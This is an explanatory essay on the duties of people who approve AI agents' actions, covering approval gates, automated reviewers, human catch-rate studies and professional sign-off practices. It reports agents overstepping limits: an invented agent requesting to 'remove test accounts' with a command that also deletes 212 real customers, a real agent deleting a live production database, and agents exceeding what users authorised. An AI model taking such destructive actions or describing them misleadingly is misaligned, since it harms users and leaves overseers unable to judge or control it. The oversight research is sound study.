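# The duties of people who approve the actions of AI agents

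## What it means to approve an AI agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. The term has no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as usually able to plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents consist of a language model connected to tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a command line, a database, an e-mail account or a payment service. These tools make an agent's mistakes more serious, because an agent that misunderstands a request and has write access to a database can damage the data, while a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

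Many agents stop before a risky step and wait for a person to decide whether to go ahead. The stopping point is an *approval gate*, and the person who decides is the *approver*. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found approval gates in 15.

### The test-accounts case

An online shop has an agent that can read and change its customer database. An employee tells the agent to tidy the database before the monthly sales report. The agent asks for permission to "remove test accounts", the dummy customers that the shop's developers created to try out the checkout. The command behind this request permanently deletes every account whose e-mail address contains the letters "test". That includes the dummy accounts, but also the accounts of 212 real customers whose addresses contain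 words like "contest" or "greatest".

The case is invented and deliberately ordinary, with no attacker and no scheming model. The employee's instruction was legitimate, and "remove test accounts" is a fair description of what the agent was trying to do, but a poor one of what the command does. A worse, real case occurred in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

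### From proposal to action

Before anything runs, the agent's model proposes an action by writing out the name of a tool (here, the database program) and the arguments for it (the deletion command).

Software outside the model then checks whether the action needs a person's approval. The simplest way is a list of rules. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, compares each proposed action with its "deny" rules, then its "ask" rules, then its "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. So if the shop allows database commands in general but has an ask rule for deletions, a deletion still needs approval. The program, not the model, applies the rules, so no text in the agent's instructions can loosen them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a person reviews whatever the deny and allow rules don't cover, and actions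 are sorted by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Codex, the coding agent from OpenAI, can instead work freely inside a sandbox, an enclosed area with limits on files and network access, and ask for approval when it needs to go outside.

An *automated reviewer* is a program, usually a second AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's actions without asking a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user if approval had been manual. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

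Anthropic has done the same in recent versions of Claude Code, where terminal sessions start by default in an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews actions, although an explicit ask rule still brings up a prompt. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends treating fixed rules as the authority on how risky an action is, because hostile text can mislead a model that reads it. Whichever method a company uses, a *referral* occurs when an automated check sends a proposed action to a human approver.

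The approver now sees a request, and requests vary greatly in how much they show. Wang and colleagues found that some prompts ask for permission with no context at all, while most show the raw command on a single line. The most informative ones show a before-and-after comparison of a changed file, or a whole plan, but these come with the rarer kinds of approval. In the shop, the approver sees the words "remove test accounts" and perhaps the command. The number 212 doesn't appear, because nobody has run the query that would produce it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) documents the same gap for agents that handle files, where the prompt shows the command but not its effect on the files. A line such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

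One remedy is to add an explanation in plain words. IMDA gives the example of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which adds a note to a long database backup command explaining that the command will make a compressed copy, where the copy will go, and that the original will not change. This helps a person who cannot read the command. It would not have helped much in the shop, where "remove test accounts" is already a plain explanation but is wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built an experimental approval screen that avoids this problem by taking its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account.

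A few products let the approver answer only yes or no, and a few let the approver edit the action before approving it or send back comments. Wang and colleagues found that the most common arrangement offers yes, no and some form of "always allow". An approver who picks "always allow" for the shop's request approves today's deletion and similar ones that the agent has not yet proposed.

When a person approves a command, the tool executes it. A refusal doesn't necessarily end the task, because the agent often tries something else. There also needs to be a rule for when the approver doesn't respond. AWS recommends setting a time limit, notifying someone else when it runs out, and blocking the action if nobody responds.

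### What a yes can cover

Most approvals cover a single command, which the approver judges on its own, but sometimes the harm comes from a combination of steps. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that asks to send a file to an auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. But several steps earlier, the agent had filled the file with the raw invoice rows that the user had said not to send.

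Approving a plan has the opposite weakness, because the approver sees the whole course of the work before any of its commands exist. "Delete the test accounts, then rebuild the report" is a sensible plan, and an approver could approve it without any way to notice the 212 customers. The approver's choice may also change who reviews the later steps. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and hand the following steps to the automated reviewer, or approve it and keep approving each edit themselves.

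Coding agents often deliver finished work as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes kept out of the main body of code until somebody approves it. The approver can read the work, test it and ask for changes before it takes effect. But approving the automated jobs attached to a pull request can do damage before the code itself is approved. *Review output from Copilot*, which covers the coding agent of the code-hosting company GitHub, warns that these jobs may have access to secrets. GitHub therefore has a separate button for approving them to run.

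A payment can't be tested after it is made, and often can't be reversed. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives the example of an expense claim. The program validates the claim, announces that it is waiting, pauses for up to seven days, and processes the expense once a person has approved it. In this sample, "validates" means checking that the amount is above zero. A real finance department would add more checks, but the sample shows that a "validated" claim may have been checked very little. The approver has to judge whether the expense is genuine and whether the company owes it.

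### Who gives it

The most common approver is probably a user answering prompts from their own agent. Nobody appointed this person or checked that they could understand the commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (the answers overlap). These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful in practice. The respondents also work in software, so they are more likely than most users to understand the requests.

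A *designated approver* is someone an organisation appoints to approve agents' actions. This might be a finance officer who releases payments or, in the shop, a database administrator who receives every request to delete customer records. Designated approvers are more likely to have the expertise but less likely to know the background, since the request comes from somebody else's agent and a conversation they weren't part of. That is why AWS advises companies to store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences before notifying the reviewer, and to make them available where the reviewer makes the decision.

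Some actions need a *second approver* in addition to the first. Cloudflare's sample code for sensitive operations counts approvals towards a required number and rejects a second approval from the same person. GitHub has a similar rule for its Copilot agent. If a project requires approvals, an approval from the person who set Copilot to work doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's automated reviewer give approvals that count towards the required number, and to limit those approvals to certain files (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default.

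### How closely a person is involved

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

1. *Agent proposes, human operates.* A person reviews and approves every action.
2. *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can step in at any time.
3. *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
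4. *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards.

The shop's deletion would wait for approval on the first two levels. On the third, it would wait only if somebody had listed deleting customer records as a critical step. On the fourth, nobody approves it, and a person only finds out later. The levels also differ in how many other requests the approver sees. On the first, "remove test accounts" might be the fortieth prompt of the morning, in between requests to read files, while on the third it might be the only one.

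### Why anyone would want a code

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval requests, as people keep clicking but stop reading. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and 33.6% of survey respondents said that they had become less careful about requests over time. Tired users also turn off approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had told Codex to allow every command beginning with the word "python", which comes close to allowing everything.

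*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Even a rested approver can show it on the first request of the day. IMDA links it especially to systems that have performed reliably in the past. If an agent has been right 300 times, an approver can reasonably infer that its next request is probably fine, but relying on that inference is a bad way to review a deletion command. Cutting the number of prompts reduces fatigue, but it does much less to prevent automation bias in an approver who has come to trust the agent.

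Both matter because the approval is often the last check. Once the shop's approver says yes, there is no further check before the command affects the 212 customers. Hossain and colleagues call the prompt the main point at which human judgement enters an agent's work, and in their experiment people who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Yet approvers can seldom learn their duties from the request itself. Companies that state these duties at all tend to do so in the manual. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code: "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." That leaves open what a review consists of, how long it should take, and whether someone who doesn't understand the command ought to refuse. Doctors who sign off results, pharmacists who verify prescriptions and programmers who review each other's code have had to answer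 similar questions.

One objection is that better screens and fewer prompts would do more good than any list of duties. There is a lot in this. No amount of conscientiousness puts the number 212 on a screen that does not show it, and it is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to use, that chooses the screen and the workload (and that IMDA holds accountable for what the agent does). But somebody still has to read the better screen, and a code can also give approvers grounds for demanding one. It might contain these duties:

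1. Know what an approval attests to, and give one only with the authority and the competence to do so.
2. Before saying yes, check what the action will touch, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it.
3. Speak up when the gate is in the wrong place, whether risky actions slip past it or trivial ones clog it.
4. Take on no more requests than one can properly examine.
5. Refuse an action that is harmful or unclear, and escalate, meaning pass the decision to someone more senior or more expert, when it is beyond one's own judgement.
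6. Record the decision and the grounds for it, so that a stranger could follow it later.
7. Accept audits, including planted tests, which are harmful-looking but harmless requests that an auditor slips into the queue to see whether the approver refuses them.
8. Answer for one's own part in the decision when an approved action does harm.

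## How well human approvers catch harmful actions

Requiring approvers to check actions and refuse harmful ones assumes that they can recognize the harmful ones if they try. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer refuses. Researchers can't calculate it from ordinary usage records, because nobody has marked which requests were harmful. They therefore have to create harmful requests, show them to people, and count the refusals.

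### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage.

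Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
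| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked. Commands that were hard for the automated reviewer were apparently harder for people too. This is evidence against the common hope that a person and an automated reviewer will make different mistakes, so that each catches what the other lets through. Adding these testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

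The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

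Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. Even near the beginning of a session, only 17% of people did not approve the command. If all 1,053 had stayed that alert, about five in six would still have approved it.

### Why an approval rate doesn't measure detection

Usage data that Anthropic published alongside the test show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively. That may well be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it, because most requests are harmless and a perfect approver would approve nearly all of them.

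Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. One approver refuses all 10, along with 290 others that were wasteful or not what she wanted. A second approver refuses 300 requests at random and usually catches none of the 10. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of 3% on average.

The 39% has a similar problem. It suggests that users read plans and have opinions about them, but a user can reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or solves the right one in an ugly way, and neither kind of rejection prevents harm. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Someone who rejects many plans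 for those reasons might still approve a command that deletes the wrong database.

A change in the approval rate over time is just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so these reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

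Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but still inspect as closely. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if the agents' code improved, which weakens this argument. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the rising approvals would be rational if it had improved.

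Anthropic also studied harm in coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as "serious" from about the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

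These sessions involved real work with real consequences, unlike the test with paid testers. But users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

"Manual approval" also doesn't mean that a person saw every action. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. Claude Code ignores these broad rules when the automated reviewer is on, but applies them in manual mode. So some of the harm in the 6.3% may have come from actions no human saw. The comparison is decent evidence about which setting is safer for a typical user, but weaker evidence about how well people review the actions they are shown.

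### How far the 13.6% carries

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. In a disposable test environment, approving a destructive command is not obviously a mistake, and a tester who noticed the danger might have approved the command anyway to get on with the task. Anthropic recorded what the testers approved, but not whether they noticed the danger. Nobody had trained them to review commands or told them that stopping dangerous ones was their job. As far as they knew, they were there to code. Their level of expertise is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text, but the caption of the chart that Willison (2026) reproduces in his post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them "paid developers".

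Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a large part of the problem with approval, as companies now arrange it, is that the user has two jobs at once: pursuing a goal with the agent and judging each of its steps as an outside expert would. A designated approver, such as a shop's database administrator, only has to judge the steps.

These conditions mostly lower the catch rate, but two others raise it. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted command was obviously dangerous. The shop's request to "remove test accounts" is a harder case because nothing in its wording is alarming.

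So the test measures what people do when they click through prompts in the middle of other work, which is how a great many approvals happen. It doesn't measure how well someone could do if reviewing were their job and they had the time and knowledge for it. Anthropic makes the same distinction. When it introduced the automated reviewer, it reported that the program had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The company wrote that the reviewer was a large improvement for users who skipped all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully. When it made the reviewer the default in August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

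Anthropic also ran the test on its own product and published it to support a product decision. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not review safely, but he points to the 11% that the automated reviewer missed. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the company's related claims about resisting hostile instructions. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for small flaws in the test's design to explain. Even so, whether automated reviewers should replace people depends on the kind of action.

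### Doctors checking AI drafts

Some doctors, who have training and a professional duty, now approve the work of AI systems every day. When a patient writes to their doctor through a web portal, an AI model drafts the reply, and the doctor edits and sends it. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation of this process by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and one of the 20 caught all four.

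Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a draft that treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the last error.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, yet only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft and still left the error in. They read the draft closely enough to improve it, but presumably judged it as a piece of writing and missed that it answered the wrong medical question.

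Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have checked less carefully because most of the drafts were fine, since automation complacency grows with reliability. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. An approver has far more reason to relax with an agent that makes one harmful request in a thousand than with a drafting tool that errs in 4 cases out of 18.

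The two-thirds figure is rough because it comes from a study with 20 physicians, four errors and no real patients. It also can't be compared directly with the 13.6%, because the tasks differ so much. But it is evidence against the idea that making approvers into professionals would be enough, since most of these physicians missed most of the errors in a kind of text they deal with daily.

### Where review removes errors

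However, *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, concludes that human review makes a meaningful difference. It cites a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of notes with clinically significant errors.

The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They carefully transcribed the recordings of 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated at two American health care organisations, then compared each transcript with the note at every stage. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, such as "adequate evaluation" where the doctor had said "inadequate evaluation".

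| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition alone | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Two groups of people reviewed these notes, and the transcriptionists made most of the corrections, removing about 91% of the significant errors. They worked in conditions that few approvers of agents have. Editing was their whole job, and they could check each draft against a recording. Each raw note also contained an average of 38 errors of all kinds, so the transcriptionists had little reason to trust the software.

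The physicians' step looks much more like an approval. The notes that came back for signature read well, and only about one in seven still contained a significant error. The physicians roughly halved the number that remained, a useful result and much better than 13.6%, though they had the advantage of having dictated the notes themselves.

Some physicians seem to have signed notes without reading them. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank marked with question marks for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians don't need medical knowledge to notice the marks, so the average result for sign-off probably mixes physicians who checked properly with others who just signed.

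O'Kane and colleagues add that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The draft that overlooked the child's ketoacidosis had such an omission, as does a deletion request that leaves out how many customers it will affect.

### Inability, or a lack of duty, time or training

An approver may miss a harmful action because checking wasn't assigned to her, she had too little time, she couldn't understand the command, or the screen didn't show enough for anyone to recognize the harm. A code of duties can do something to make checking her job and can help her demand more time or training, but it can't do much about missing information. Several experiments vary one of these conditions, but none is conclusive.

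The clearest evidence on the effect of duty comes from code review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change containing two security flaws. One group received no special instructions. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and its members were about eight times as likely to detect the flaws. Two more groups received the same instruction and a security checklist, which for one group was short and tailored to the flaws in the code, but neither checklist significantly improved detection further. Since the groups were otherwise alike, many people in the first group must have had the skill to find the flaws but not used it. However, an instruction given just before a single review is a stronger reminder than a duty someone agreed to months ago.

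Developers also seem to apply their care unevenly. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A general lack of skill or conscientiousness doesn't explain this. Awareness of the danger didn't seem to help, since developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than the rest. Accountability may help more. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes face more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported spending more effort on correcting AI drafts, although they also had more complicated cases to write up.

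In a study of information and time, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers act as reviewers. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens and decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
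| User's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The last change to the screen only rearranged the facts, and its effect was too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Better screens took about twice as long to use and made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Even with the best screen, these volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the rearranged screen or the plain log.

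Technical training may matter less than one would expect, at least when the request is in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people decided whether to approve each of 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and spent about eight seconds on each decision. One of those actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome from an assistant and which 30 of the 34 approved. Excluding it, the group blocked about 68%. Reducing the number of prompts did not help by itself. In another group, a model decided 8 of the 18 actions, and people blocked 53.9%.

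These figures are four or five times the 13.6%, and part of the difference surely comes from telling people to review. The high proportion of harmful requests probably also contributed. They made up half of the total in one experiment and 7 out of 18 in the other, and someone who has just refused two requests will look hard at the third. In real use, an approver might see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one. No experiment described here combines a clear duty to review with harmful actions that are as rare as in real use.

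An experiment could build on Anthropic's design, which placed one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, and randomly assign testers to five groups. The first group would work as the original testers did. The second would be told at the start that they were accountable for every approval. The third would be told the same but have no coding task of their own, so they would have time to review each request. The fourth would work under the same conditions as the third, but with training in reading commands. The fifth would be warned, just before the dangerous command appeared, that something might be wrong with the next request, and could take as long as they liked to review it.

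The last group's catch rate would show roughly what people can detect. If it was low, either people would be unable to recognize harmful commands or the screen would be hiding the relevant facts, and no duty could fix either problem. If it was high but the second group did no better than the first, people would have the ability, but stating the duty would not be enough to make them use it. The third and fourth groups would show what time and training add. The researchers would also need to vary the commands, from obviously destructive ones to requests like the shop's, and to count refusals of harmless requests, because an approver who refused everything would catch every harmful one.

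This experiment would need no more people than the 1,053 testers Anthropic has already recruited. Five groups of about 210 would give at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 25%. A single session would still miss the effect that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which people who rely on automated systems for a long time lose the skills they need to oversee them. Researchers would have to test the same approvers again after months in the job to detect that loss.

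## What an approval certifies and who may give it

When the shop's approver says yes to "remove test accounts", she might mean that she saw the request, that she checked what the command would do, or that she takes responsibility for the result. Her colleagues can't tell which, because she would click the same button whichever she meant. An *attestation* is the statement of fact that others may take a person to be making by signing or approving something. A code of conduct for approvers has to specify which attestation an approval carries, and software developers, doctors, engineers and lawyers have already made different choices.

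### Sign-off in the Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send each other proposed changes, called patches, by e-mail. Each patch carries tags, which are lines naming a person and the part they played. Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* gives each tag its own meaning:

| Tag | What it certifies about the person |
|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | Wrote the patch, or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open-source code |
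| Acked-by | Has at least looked at the patch and accepts it, perhaps only the part that affects their own code |
| Tested-by | Tested the patch successfully in some environment |
| Reviewed-by | Carried out a technical review and found the patch acceptable |
| Cc | Had the chance to comment and didn't |

Of these tags, only Cc can be added to a patch without any action by the person it names. The record therefore distinguishes people who never replied from people who approved. An approval gate that counted silence as approval would lose that distinction.

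Acked-by comes close to "I saw this". Ojeda (2025), in *Clarify difference between Acked-by and Reviewed-by*, proposed explaining that maintainers may use it when they are happy for a patch to go in but haven't reviewed it thoroughly. Reviewed-by means "I checked this", and a "Reviewer's statement of oversight" sets out what that involves. Corbet (2007), in *RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight*, drafted it because developers had begun to use the tag without first discussing its meaning. In its current form, the reviewer states that they:

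- carried out a technical review to judge whether the patch is appropriate and ready;
- told the submitter about any problems or questions, and are satisfied with the response;
- believe that the patch is worthwhile and free of known issues that would argue against including it;
- don't guarantee that it will do its job in any given situation.

In the debate over the draft, the developer Neil Brown thought the part about problems and questions was too detailed. Corbet replied that the process was crucial because Reviewed-by "shouldn't be a rubber stamp".

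The statement suits approvals of agents' actions quite well because it commits reviewers only to what they control, which is having done some work and holding an opinion, and not to the outcome. Besides checking for mistakes, a review includes agreeing that the change makes sense in the first place, as one of the developers pointed out when they returned to the subject in 2026. If the author changes a patch substantially after the review, the tag no longer applies and the author should remove it.

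Since version 7.0, the kernel has also had a rule on code written with AI. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting where maintainers treated human accountability for patches as non-negotiable. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by tag. The person submitting the code has to review all of it, make sure it complies with the licensing rules, add their own tag and take full responsibility for it.

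A developer who adds the Signed-off-by tag to an agent's work now takes on the duties of reviewing the code and answering for its faults. The certificate behind the tag covers where the code came from and whether the signer may pass it on, but it includes neither of these duties. The developer has to read a separate document to learn about them. Approvers of agents are in a similar position when their duties are in the manual and the screen shows only a button.

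In *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person* (May 2026), Kozlowski proposed restricting Reviewed-by to a "person with known identity", arguing that tools can't make statements or take responsibility for a review. Corbet accepted the change five days later. Reviewers can still use tools. But when an automated reviewer clears an action by itself, nobody has attested to anything, and a company that counts the clearance as an approval should at least call it something else.

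### Doctors who supervise doctors

In American teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in training) treat patients under the supervision of a teaching physician, who can bill Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The Medicare regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, generally allows payment only if the teaching physician was present for the key portion of the service. In surgery, the physician must be present for all the critical portions, but not for the opening and closing of the surgical field. In a procedure done through an endoscope, a camera that shows the inside of the body, the physician must be present for the entire viewing, presumably because an important finding could appear at any moment.

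The physician also has to document having been there. CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), an instruction from the agency that runs Medicare, gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable notes. A physician could write "I saw and evaluated the patient" and add that they agreed with the resident's findings and plan. "Seen and agree" with a signature was not acceptable, and neither was a signature alone. CMS explained that a reader can't tell from such notes whether the physician was present, evaluated the patient or had any involvement in the plan.

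A physician who never entered the room can write the acceptable sentence just as quickly. But that sentence would then be a false claim about a particular event, which an auditor could check against the physician's schedule, whereas "seen and agree" is almost too vague to be false. An attestation can't ensure that approvers look at what they approve, but if it is specific enough, those who didn't look have to lie to sign it.

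CMS has since relaxed the paperwork. Its *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) allows other members of the team to write the note as long as the physician signs and dates it. Physicians may also use macros, commands that insert ready-made text, but a note that consists only of macros is insufficient. The note must describe what was done for that patient on that date. A statement printed above an "approve" button is also ready-made text, so approvers should have to add something about the specific action they are approving.

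Physical presence has also become less important. PYA's *Navigating Permanent Changes to Direct Supervision and Teaching Physician Requirements* explains that teaching physicians may now permanently use live video to supervise residents' telehealth services. For simpler visits at some primary care centres, the physician needn't be present at all. Under the 2011 instruction, a physician using this exception could supervise at most four residents, could have no other responsibilities at the time, and had to review each patient's history, findings, diagnosis and treatment plan during the visit or immediately after it. So CMS accepted review in place of presence, but only for routine care. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while doing other work would not meet the requirement to have no other responsibilities.

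### Engineers and lawyers

American engineers may put their professional seal only on work done under their *responsible charge*, which the national council of licensing boards defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' position statement on the term adds that reviewing drawings after they are prepared, without being involved in the design, is not enough. The society's code of ethics also forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence.

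Most approvals of agents' actions would be improper by this standard, since the approver usually first sees the action after the agent has prepared it. That seems too strict for a single command. If a command deletes accounts, for example, the approver can run a query that lists every account it would remove. A drawing of a bridge is harder to check because it depends on hundreds of choices about loads, soil and materials that a reader can't recover from the sheet. Some agents' actions are more like the drawing. If an agent has worked out a payment from three months of invoices and a disputed contract, the final request shows little of what makes the payment right or wrong. The approver of such a payment should be someone who followed the work or has time to redo the important parts.

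Lawyers may sign work they didn't supervise, but they have to look into it first. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or will likely have it. The signer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". The committee that drafted the 1983 version noted that what counts as reasonable could depend on how much time the lawyer had and whether they had to rely on a client for the facts.

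*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a case in the federal court in Wyoming, shows how the rule applies to AI. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a document that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had used his firm's AI tool to add case law and hadn't checked its output. Two colleagues had also signed the document without reading it. The judge fined the first lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined each of the others $1,000. The two colleagues had neither used the AI tool nor written the document, but they had signed without making any inquiry of their own, which is also the most likely fault of an approver.

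### A three-line attestation

For most approvals, "I saw this" is too weak, because it is true of someone who glanced at the words "remove test accounts" and clicked. "I take responsibility for whatever happens" is too strong, because the approver didn't build the agent, choose its permissions or design the screen. The kernel's statement and Rule 11 suggest something in between, in which the approver certifies a check and answers for the judgement based on it. It could read:

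1. I have checked for myself what this action will change, which is: ______.
2. I know enough about this kind of action to judge it, I have the authority to approve it, and I was free to refuse.
3. I believe it should go ahead now and know of no serious reason against it. I answer for this judgement but don't guarantee the result.

In the shop, the employee who asked for the tidy-up could fill the blank only with "the test accounts", repeating the agent's description without checking it. He also can't read database commands, so he couldn't honestly claim to know enough to judge one. The request would have to go to the database administrator, who could list the accounts that the command matches before deciding. She would then have to write something like "the test accounts and 212 customers", and couldn't honestly certify that she knows of no serious reason against the deletion.

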